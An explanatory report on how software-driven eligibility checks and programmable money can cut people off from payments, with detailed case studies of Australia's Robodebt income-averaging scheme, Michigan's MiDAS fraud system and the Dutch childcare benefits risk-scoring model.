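# Programmable Money and Automated Eligibility Systems as Instruments of Control

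## How software can make money and benefits conditional

Most money that reaches people from a government or through a bank comes with conditions. A pension goes to people above a certain age, and an unemployment payment goes to people with little other income. Banks and companies may not deal with people or organizations on official sanctions lists. Clerks used to check such conditions by hand. Software now does much of the checking, and in some systems it also stops the money when a check fails.

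A *conditional exclusion* is the loss of money, a benefit or a service because software finds a condition unmet. The term covers both correct and mistaken refusals. A man whose income is above the limit and a man whose employer mistyped his salary as above it both lose the payment, and their cases look alike when it is refused.

Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, called the wider development the "digital welfare state" in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), a report to the United Nations General Assembly. He drew on some 60 submissions from 34 countries. The examples he collected are useful for showing where things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

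### One payment, from application to purchase

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for an income-tested benefit. *Can Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies Improve the Delivery of Social Safety Nets?* (Nikitin, Schmalholz and Bloch, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divides the process of paying her into identification, selection, payment delivery, payment administration and use. Most descriptions of welfare delivery leave out the last step. The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025), for instance, lists assessing, enrolling, providing and managing. The IMF paper includes use because some payment platforms can also control what the recipient buys. Software can stop the woman's money at six points in this process.

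An applicant must first prove who she is. If that check fails, she cannot go any further, however poor she is. In India, applicants use a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, a photograph and an iris scan, and more than 1.2 billion people had one when Alston wrote. In 2019 Kenya tried to require a national biometric card for all government services. Its High Court issued an interim order that allowed only voluntary registration and barred the government from making benefits depend on it.

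The next step is to apply the eligibility rule, a stated test such as an income limit. Software usually does this through data matching, which compares different bodies' records about one person to find discrepancies. Ontario automated this step in 2014 with a customised IBM package. A year later, the province's auditor reported 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get clients treated fairly.

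The agency may also use a statistical model to give the claim a risk score. These scores are usually meant to detect fraud, but Austria has used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories that determine how much help they get. A Polish court ruled a similar scheme unconstitutional in 2018.

Once payments start, a claimant has to keep qualifying by reporting job applications, earnings and changes of address. In 2018, Sweden's employment service had to withdraw a digital system for dealing with jobseekers because as many as 15 per cent of its decisions were probably wrong.

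Benefits can also limit what people buy in shops. American food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, SNAP), which use a separate card network, cover groceries but not alcohol, tobacco or restaurant meals.

Last, a bank or payment company can freeze an account, for example because of a court order or a name that matches a sanctions list. A freeze can affect people who never applied for anything, and it blocks access to wages and savings as well as the benefit. Nikitin and colleagues describe a narrower power, in which a digital wallet is programmed to let a welfare agency take back misdirected or unspent money after it has arrived. They add that the agency would need a legal basis for doing this, and perhaps the wallet holder's consent.

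Different organizations run these checks, often on each other's data. The woman sees only that no money came, and she may well complain to an office that played no part in stopping the payment.

### Rules, scores and flags

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, and anyone who has the rule and the woman's payslips can check the answer. The answer can still be wrong if the records are false or the programmers coded a different test from the one in the law, but in either case there is a specific mistake to identify.

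A risk score is a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or a loan to go unpaid. It describes how people who resemble the woman have behaved. She can't refute it with a payslip, because her claim can be correct even if its score is 80 per cent. Alston objects to basing any decision about an individual's rights on predictions from group behaviour, and adds that agencies often keep their methods secret and that scoring can entrench existing discrimination. The defence of scoring is that an agency can't inspect every claim, so it needs some way to choose which ones to check.

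A model that seems accurate can still flag mostly good claims when serious errors are rare. If 2,000 claims in a hypothetical set of 100,000 contain a serious error, a model that catches 80 per cent of the bad claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will flag 1,600 bad claims and 4,900 good ones. About three out of four flagged people are then false positives, meaning people flagged or refused who in fact met the condition. Raising the cut-off for flagging a claim would reduce that proportion but miss more bad claims, and where to set it is a policy choice that no model can make.

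Whether those 4,900 people suffer much depends on what a flag does. If it prompts an inquiry, an official rings up, asks for a document and closes the file. If it stops the payment, 4,900 households lose their income. The second arrangement is an automated decision: a decision with legal or similarly serious effect that software makes without meaningful human judgment. (Rules can produce automated decisions just as scores can. The two distinctions are independent.)

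Human review, in which an official checks a software result before or after it takes effect, is supposed to keep flags from becoming decisions. It does so only if the official has the time, information and authority to disagree. Agencies also commonly suspend payment while they investigate a flag, which is formally only an inquiry but has the effect of a decision for someone without savings.

### Cash, bank deposits and central bank digital currency

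The later control points, the shop and the freeze, depend on what kind of money the woman has. A banknote is a claim on the central bank. *Central bank digital currencies* (2023), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, explains that a bank deposit is a claim on a commercial bank, and the depositor may lose money if that bank fails. A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that, like a banknote, is a direct claim on a central bank. Retail CBDCs are for the public, while wholesale CBDCs are for banks settling payments with each other and matter little to anyone on benefits.

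For an ordinary household, bank deposits and digital euros differ little in safety. Cannataci, Fehrensen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Euro*, a critique of the European Central Bank's plans, point out that insurance generally covers European bank deposits up to €100,000, while a person could hold only about €3,000 in digital euros. Who can see and block payments matters more here. The right-hand column below follows the "typical" design that central banks have been converging on, according to Nikitin and colleagues.

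| | Cash | Bank deposit | Typical retail CBDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim on | Central bank | Commercial bank | Central bank |
| Interest | None | Sometimes | None |
| Cap on holdings | Not in the money itself | Usually none | Yes, per wallet |
| Who can see a payment | Payer and payee | The banks involved | The intermediary, plus authorised parties who see pseudonyms |
| Who can block a payment | Nobody, short of seizing the notes | The bank, or an authority that instructs it | The intermediary or the platform's operator, depending on design |

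A CBDC differs from cash much more than from a bank account, which a bank can already monitor and freeze. Nikitin and colleagues warn that a large transfer, such as flood relief, could exceed the cap on a CBDC wallet and fail. Central banks want caps mainly to keep people from emptying their bank accounts in a crisis, so any condition the caps placed on aid would be unintended.

Most central banks are exploring a central bank digital currency (CBDC), but few have launched one. BIS's *Advancing in tandem* (2025) found that 85 of 93 surveyed central banks were exploring CBDCs in 2024, with wholesale work further along. The Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria had live retail versions by then. *Russian finance ministry begins paying salaries in CBDC* (King, 2026) reported in October that the ministry had begun paying salaries in digital rubles and that any citizen can ask for the conversion. The Bank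 of Israel paused its retail project in November, according to kiffmeister (2026), in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261124)*, a newsletter by a former IMF specialist.

### Programmable payments and programmable money

A programmable payment, such as a standing order, transfers ordinary money automatically once a condition is met. Programmable money has built-in limits on who can spend it, where, when and on what. For example, it might expire in June or be usable only for food.

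People with opposite interests accept this distinction. Wolfram Seidemann runs G+D Currency Technology, which sells CBDC systems. Writing for OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and investors, he uses the distinction to argue that CBDCs should allow programmable payments without making the money itself programmable. *CBDC Governance* (2024), a working paper from a Canadian think tank, makes the same distinction and recommends prohibiting programmable money. It also raises the concern that a later government could override a system's original safeguards.

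*Digital currencies* (2023), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, stresses that the parties to a programmable payment usually consent to it, whereas a state could impose programmable money on everyone. This distinction suits trade finance better than welfare. Nikitin and colleagues imagine a program that pays a poor family as soon as a clinic's records show that a child has been vaccinated. The family can spend the money on anything, so this is a programmable payment. But if the clinic keeps no digital records, the family gets nothing, and a ban on programmable money would not prevent that.

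Restricting money doesn't require a CBDC either. George, Dryja and Narula (2023) argue in *A Framework for Programmability in Digital Currency* that programmability and restrictions on use are separate properties. They use "programmable money" more broadly than central bankers do, to mean money whose users can attach programs to it. Restriction comes mainly from control over permissions, and a government could impose it by ordering ordinary banks to add rules to their payment software. SNAP is one example of restriction without a CBDC. In *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261127)*, kiffmeister (2026) reports that South Korea's central bank is trying another, business expense accounts that have built-in spending rules and use tokens representing commercial bank deposits.

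Purpose-bound money is an intermediate form: ordinary digital money with attached spending conditions that are removed once someone spends it as required. Australia's disability insurance agency tested a similar system using tokens backed by normal bank deposits. Each client's tokens had their own conditions on timing, amount and type of service, and a provider who had delivered an eligible service could exchange them for payment within seconds.

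Survey figures on "programmable" CBDCs need some care because the label can cover anything from a standing order to money that expires. Central Banking's *Half of planned CBDCs designed to be programmable* found that seven of 14 institutions in a 2025 survey were building in programmable features.

### Error, indifference and coercion

A payment can stop because of honest error, indifference to error or deliberate coercion, and nobody can tell which from the stopped payment alone. Public debate tends to conflate faulty databases with the punishment of dissidents. Distinguishing the three causes is useful mostly because they leave different evidence.

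In a case of honest error, the agency believes, with some reason, that its system works. The evidence would probably include tests from before the launch, legal advice supporting the method, and prompt correction and repayment once the fault is discovered. The Swedish reversal might fit, but the service's withdrawal of its system doesn't show how long officials had known about the fault.

Indifference means that officials know, or could easily find out, that they are cutting off people who met the conditions, and carry on. The evidence is mostly in dated records, such as an auditor's warning, a run of lost appeals, or legal advice that nobody acted on. The argument over Robodebt, Australia's scheme of automated welfare debts, is largely about documents like these. Missing records can also be evidence. If an agency carefully totals its savings from stopped payments but never counts how many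 it stopped wrongly, it has chosen not to find out. An honest error can also become indifference. To judge whether it has, it helps to know when the first credible warning arrived and what happened in the following weeks.

Deliberate coercion means cutting off people's money to make them do something or to punish them for something they did. The evidence for it includes the text of the order, whom it names, how soon it followed their conduct, and what they must do to get the money back. Error rates are of little use in identifying coercion, because a coercive system can be perfectly accurate, and improving its accuracy makes it more effective.

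Ordinary welfare conditions are awkward cases because many of them exist to change behaviour. A rule that jobseekers must apply for work is deliberate pressure, and Alston lists "behavioural modification goals" among the things that have often come with digitisation. Such a rule may be coercive and still be justified, depending on factors such as whether a legislature adopted it openly and whether the people under it can comply. In a single scheme, a minister can choose a harsh condition on purpose, programmers can implement it badly, and managers can ignore the complaints.

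### Four questions for each case

It is easier to establish how a system works than to prove why an organisation uses it, and organisations rarely have just one motive. Four questions about how the system works cover most of what matters to the person who has lost the money.

1. Who sets the condition? It may be a parliament, an agency, a bank, a software supplier or a foreign government. The answer determines who can change it, and whether the affected person has any vote or contract that gives her a hold over them.
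2. Who must prove what? The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and it may lie with the agency or with the person. If an agency has to prove that it overpaid someone six years ago, a lost payslip is the agency's problem. If she has to disprove it, the same lost payslip becomes her debt.
3. What happens by default when data are missing? Payment can continue until someone establishes a problem, or stop until someone establishes that there is none. In the vaccination example the money never moves without a record, so the families of the worst-equipped clinics lose out.
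4. How fast can a person get the decision reversed? The relevant comparison is with how long she can live without the money. Software can stop a payment in seconds, while an appeal usually moves at the speed of an office, and winning it a year later won't undo an eviction in the second month.

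## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from people whose declared earnings did not match their tax records. Officials called the system the Online Compliance Intervention, but most people knew it as Robodebt. Its central calculation was a single division that anyone could check by hand. Recipients, lawyers and tribunal members did so and told the government the calculation was wrong years before the scheme stopped.

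The government asserted unlawful debts of at least $1.763 billion (Australian dollars) against about 433,000 people, and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. They cover every debt based on the unlawful method, including debts asserted against some people who did owe something. Nobody seems to know how many such people there were, so Robodebt has no reliable false-positive rate.

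### From tax record to debt

Two departments shared responsibility for welfare. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed the scheme and ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy and law.

DHS had matched its records with the tax office's for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, made the employer supply more detailed pay records. Catherine Holmes, who led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence) into the scheme, describes this older procedure in the overview of her findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

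Robodebt started from 866,857 discrepancies in three financial years, and software took over most of the officer's work.

1. The software compared the pay an employer had reported to the tax office with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. Where the two differed, DHS wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain the difference. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.
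3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year, so 26 fortnights.
4. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. It added these up into a debt, to which DHS could add a 10 per cent penalty.
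5. DHS then collected the money. It cut current benefits, demanded repayment plans from former recipients, sent in private debt collectors and seized tax refunds.

DHS also took money directly from bank accounts. In 2017, it took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

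At step 3, even people who cooperated could end up with a wrong debt. Someone who saw that the annual figure was correct would naturally confirm it, and nobody told them that DHS would then use it to calculate a debt. Many others never replied, some because DHS had written to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. In trials in 2015 only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would produce most of the debts. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 76 per cent of the people in the online system, or 99,404 recipients.

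The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who often no longer had the records they needed. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it could count one job twice if it failed to match the employer's name. These were ordinary faults that DHS could repair, whereas the averaging was part of the design.

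### A worked example of income averaging

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100 a fortnight. The real income tests were more complicated.

A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. His job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights he earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
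| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he should lose, on actual earnings | No benefit claimed | $0 |
| Benefit he should lose, on averaged earnings | No benefit claimed | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |

His employer reports 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although he owes nothing.

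A woman who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, drew the same benefit for 13 of them and declared no earnings would really owe $5,850. Her employer would also report $26,000, so her annual record would be identical to the man's, and no software could tell them apart from those records alone. Pay records for each fortnight would distinguish them, and DHS had the power to demand these from employers and had done so in the past. Exact employment dates would also have cleared the man, but employers did not have to give the tax office anything more precise than the financial year.

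Averaging does the least harm to people with steady jobs, few of whom need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that it was especially likely to be inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### Why averaging was unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight, because someone with no work in March needs help in March, however much they earned the previous November. DHS's software tested a different condition from the one Parliament had set.

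An average can be evidence of actual earnings if the person's pay was constant. Without some reason to think it was, DHS had no evidence of an overpayment and so no basis for demanding money. The penalty was even harder to justify, because it required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered the legal grounds for it.

Officials defended Robodebt by saying it did not change how DHS assessed income, because compliance officers had long used averaging "as a last resort". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reports on a later investigation of six people involved, accepts that the older practice existed and that two of the scheme's designers sincerely saw no difference in principle. But the practical difference was large, because officers had averaged after looking for pay records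 and failing to find enough, while under Robodebt DHS averaged before any official had looked.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In a February 2015 paper, DHS officials told ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison that, in DSS's view, the plan would need new legislation. Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the paper on 20 February and let the departments develop the proposal.

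By 3 March the legal objection was gone from the proposal. The new version did not mention averaging, and it said that no legislation was needed and that the way DHS assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

In September 2016, DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By Christmas the press was full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. A young man's suicide was also reported. In December the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a cause of the errors. In Holmes's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and the government should have abandoned or drastically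 revised it then.

DHS paused the scheme for repairs in January 2017. It resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April that the scheme's rules followed the law. The Ombudsman had asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS first sent a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, and left out the contrary advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, DSS officials supplied it but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the design to meet the objection. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report when people questioned the scheme.

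Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from February 2016, also took the dispute to the media. The Royal Commission found that he had used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from and discourage criticism. It called this an abuse of his power, in a passage that Beach quotes. Tudge has rejected the finding.

### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

Recipients could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside robodebts because averaging alone could not prove an overpayment. Other members reached the same conclusion.

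If DHS disagreed with the decisions, it could have referred them to DSS for an appeal to the tribunal's second tier. If it did not appeal, it should have stopped averaging. It did neither, and instead recalculated the winner's debt from other evidence, as the tribunal had directed, while continuing to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so the next recipient had no way of knowing that others had already won on the same point. An appeal would have made the argument public. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission concluded that the lack of appeals had shielded DSS from the bad publicity they would have brought.

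Each appeal could correct only one debt, and only the department could change the method after repeated losses. Recipients also had to understand their debt well enough to appeal, which was nearly impossible from the notices because DHS did not explain its calculations.

One tribunal decision led DSS to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, in 2018. That August, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. DSS never had the advice finalized and never acted on it.

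Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised DHS in March that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. DHS chose to recalculate the debt to nil, hoping to end the proceedings, rather than argue its case and get a ruling. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He replied in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that earnings were steady over exactly the period the employer had declared.

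On 19 November that year, the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts from averaging alone, nearly five years after the first legal advice. The government settled with Amato later that month, and as part of the settlement the court declared that averaged tax data was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed.

### Who was to blame

Judges and investigators have reached different conclusions about what the government knew of the scheme's illegality, partly because they saw different documents. Murphy, the judge who approved the first compensation settlement in 2021, criticised a "massive failure of public administration" but was not persuaded that the government had known the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported his remark that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than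 a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission, which the next government set up in 2022, then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In July 2023 Holmes described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis. She referred six people, including Morrison, to the anti-corruption commission. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the agency at first declined to pursue them because the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct. The agency reversed that decision and began investigating in April 2025.

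In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had told two DSS officials in 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they made during the investigation. ACOSS (2026), the welfare council that had written to the minister in 2016, said the findings would be devastating for the people harmed.

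The two inquiries differ most over Morrison. Both accept that officials told him in February 2015 that the plan needed legislation. Holmes thought Morrison should have asked why this advice disappeared without explanation a few weeks later, and that by not asking he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". The anti-corruption commission replied that departments often change their views while developing a proposal, that this proposal was one of 51 in the same budget submission, and that ministers rely on their departments' signed assurances. It added that if he had asked, DSS would probably have told him that it now understood how the scheme complied with the law.

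That last point is a guess about a conversation that never happened, and it is more relevant to whether asking would have helped than to whether he should have asked. The commission's finding that he was not dishonest is better supported, because every official who gave evidence on the matter denied that he had told them he wanted to avoid legislation.

Morrison apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the 2026 findings had vindicated him. He wrote that department officials had conceived the scheme and that it began operating after he had left the portfolio. He blamed the failures during his time as minister on wrong advice from the departments and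 again expressed sympathy for those affected.

In 2015, then, there was some honest error, along with deception by at least one senior official. Honest error is a much weaker explanation from 2017 on, when the government kept collecting despite public complaints, tribunal losses and eventually outside legal advice. The claimants had added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach similarly thought this claim was stronger for the period from 2017, but because of the settlement, no court will decide it.

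### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government began refunding debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging, and cancelled what people had not yet paid. Holmes puts the refunds at $746 million. The first class action settlement added $112 million. (Reports of a $1.2 billion settlement include the refunds and cancelled debts.)

The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that had funded part of the litigation receives $35 million out of the compensation. People can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment:

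- People from whom the government collected more than they owed can get $1,750 without proving any further loss.
- People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss that qualifies for compensation.
- An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness.
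- People close to someone whose death a robodebt materially contributed to can also claim, if they developed such an illness as a result.

People who got a letter but whose debts DHS worked out from income details they had supplied themselves get nothing.

The settlement process repeats some of the scheme's faults in a milder form. People had to register, which the first settlement had not required, and one objector pointed out that the most disadvantaged were the least likely to realise this. Another complained that many victims had no medical evidence because they had been too poor at the time to see a doctor. Beach considered the requirements proportionate because the fund was limited. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

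Recipients pay no tax on the money and don't have to report it to Centrelink as income. They do have to report changes in their bank balances and assets, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start making individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

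Robodebt's planned savings eventually grew to $4.7 billion, but the scheme saved only $406 million and cost $971 million, InQueensland (2023) reported from the Royal Commission's findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The government has changed its budget rules to require legal advice with proposals like Robodebt, but a law on automated decisions is still only planned.

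### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had made a very similar mistake two years earlier. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. MiDAS averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned the average to each week, a method a federal judge called "income-spreading" in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*

When the records seemed to conflict with a claim, MiDAS issued a questionnaire through the claimant's online account. Because it searched six years back, some questionnaires went to the dormant accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming. Others were never sent. A claimant who did not reply within ten days, or who picked certain answers, received a default finding of intentional fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The state then seized tax refunds and part of people's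 wages. This was harsher than Robodebt, because the software treated an unanswered message as proof of dishonesty. MiDAS, which the judge in the court's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) described as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", reached these findings with fixed decision trees.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. A second review covered cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of the 14,454 cases it had looked at, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This rate may be lower because staff caught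 some errors or because their cases were stronger to begin with.

In the second review, 72 per cent of reversals were made because wages had been averaged, a practice the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. Only 5 per cent were made because the review found no overpayment. The reversal rates therefore measure how often the agency could not support an accusation of fraud, which could be quite different from the share of claimants who had received the right amount.

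Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, the month after Robodebt began. By then, the state had accused about 40,000 people of fraud. A class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended in a US$20 million settlement shared by about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement covers only those who had to pay, or whose tax refunds the state took, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023). The court gave final approval in January 2024.

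## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt's software, which calculated debts itself, the Dutch software mainly picked which parents officials would check. The officials then stopped payments and demanded money back, and the courts read the law so strictly that one missing receipt could cost a family a whole year's benefit. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018.

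The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government's algorithm probably never selected most of the families involved, although campaigners and academics often cite the scandal as a leading example of harm from such a system.

### Paying first and checking later

Childcare benefit repays part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. It covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 583,000 households receive it, according to the investigation of the scandal by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Toeslagen, a division of the tax authority, runs the scheme and is called "the benefits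 office" here.

Parents apply using estimates of their income and childcare costs. The benefits office starts paying advances within eight weeks, usually before anyone has checked the claim. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount, and parents repay any excess. This gets money to parents when the childcare bill arrives, but honest parents often end up owing some of it back.

Paying before checking also made fraud easy. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The case caused an outcry in 2013 and strengthened a political push against fraud that had begun around 2011. The benefits office had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Amnesty International, drawing on a parliamentary report, argues that this rewarded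 officials for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was right.

### How the model chose claims to check

From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month, just before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. It worked as follows:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims.
2. Training produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators. These included income, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the distance from home to the childcare provider, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
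3. The software used the scorecard to give each new or changed claim a risk score from 0 to 1. Claims similar to past incorrect ones scored higher.
4. The claims with the highest scores went to officials, who checked them by hand and decided whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

Staff gave the regulator different accounts of the cut-off. According to one, officials received the 100 highest-scoring claims, while according to another, they checked nearly all claims scoring above 0.8 and some below it. The benefits office later counted 26,054 childcare checks between 2014 and 2019, or about 360 a month.

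The office retrained the model from time to time on new examples, and analysts chose which indicators were available to it. Amnesty International therefore overstates the model's independence when it describes it as a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked without programmers' involvement. It is better established that the officials who used the model could not see which indicators had produced a high score. An official received a claim knowing only that the software had rated it high-risk, and had to look for a problem without knowing what kind.

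A high score delayed payment of a new claim until an official had dealt with it. If a parent had asked to change an existing claim, the benefits office kept paying the old amount in the meantime. These details from the office's own undated study, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, qualify Amnesty International's statement that selection led immediately to suspension.

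The check itself could do much more damage. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of the childcare cases the model had selected, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. These figures don't show how many of the selected claims were false positives. Officials had written to parents asking for evidence in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946 of them. Of the 10,181 stopped benefits, 6,699 followed a letter with no reminder. Some of those parents were surely not entitled to the money, but others may have missed a letter or been unable to find a document.

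The model's selections were far from a cross-section of parents. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), a study the government sent to parliament, compared people selected for childcare checks with everyone receiving the benefit:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
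| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median time since the applicant's citizen number was activated | 2 years | 28 years |

The tax authority acknowledged that low income had raised the model's score since at least March 2016, as NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reported. The government explained this partly by saying that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That risk is a reason to help them get their claims right early, which officials said was the model's purpose. But a check could end in the loss of the whole benefit, and the model directed checks at the people who could least afford that loss.

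### Nationality searches, group investigations and the blacklist

Officials also found suspects without the model. In July 2013, for example, a staff member ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to see whether claims from any group were rising. The benefits office later deleted most of the results, so nobody can establish how long the counts continued.

In 2014, officials twice retrieved applicants' records by nationality. The first search followed the tax office's discovery of false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 tax returns filed from one internet address, which tax officials linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The benefits office responded by pulling the records of all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Its own analysts found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and thought any pattern was more likely to reflect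 where people lived. The second search came after two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again. Officials retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarian applicants from a seven-month period, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

The group investigations mostly concerned childcare agencies. A team called CAF, set up in 2013, looked for people who organised fraud on behalf of many claimants. It acted on tips about problems such as childminders' false timesheets or incomplete contracts, then examined the parents who used the agency. In 2014 the benefits office stopped payments to 232 families who used the same agency. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately harsh to them.

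These investigations also used the model's risk scores. The tax authority told the regulator that CAF used them only to add information to existing tips, never to select cases. But the government's 2022 study found that the benefits office had also added the scores to assessments by a screening team that helped decide when to start CAF investigations. A high score could therefore count against a parent even if the model never selected her claim for a check.

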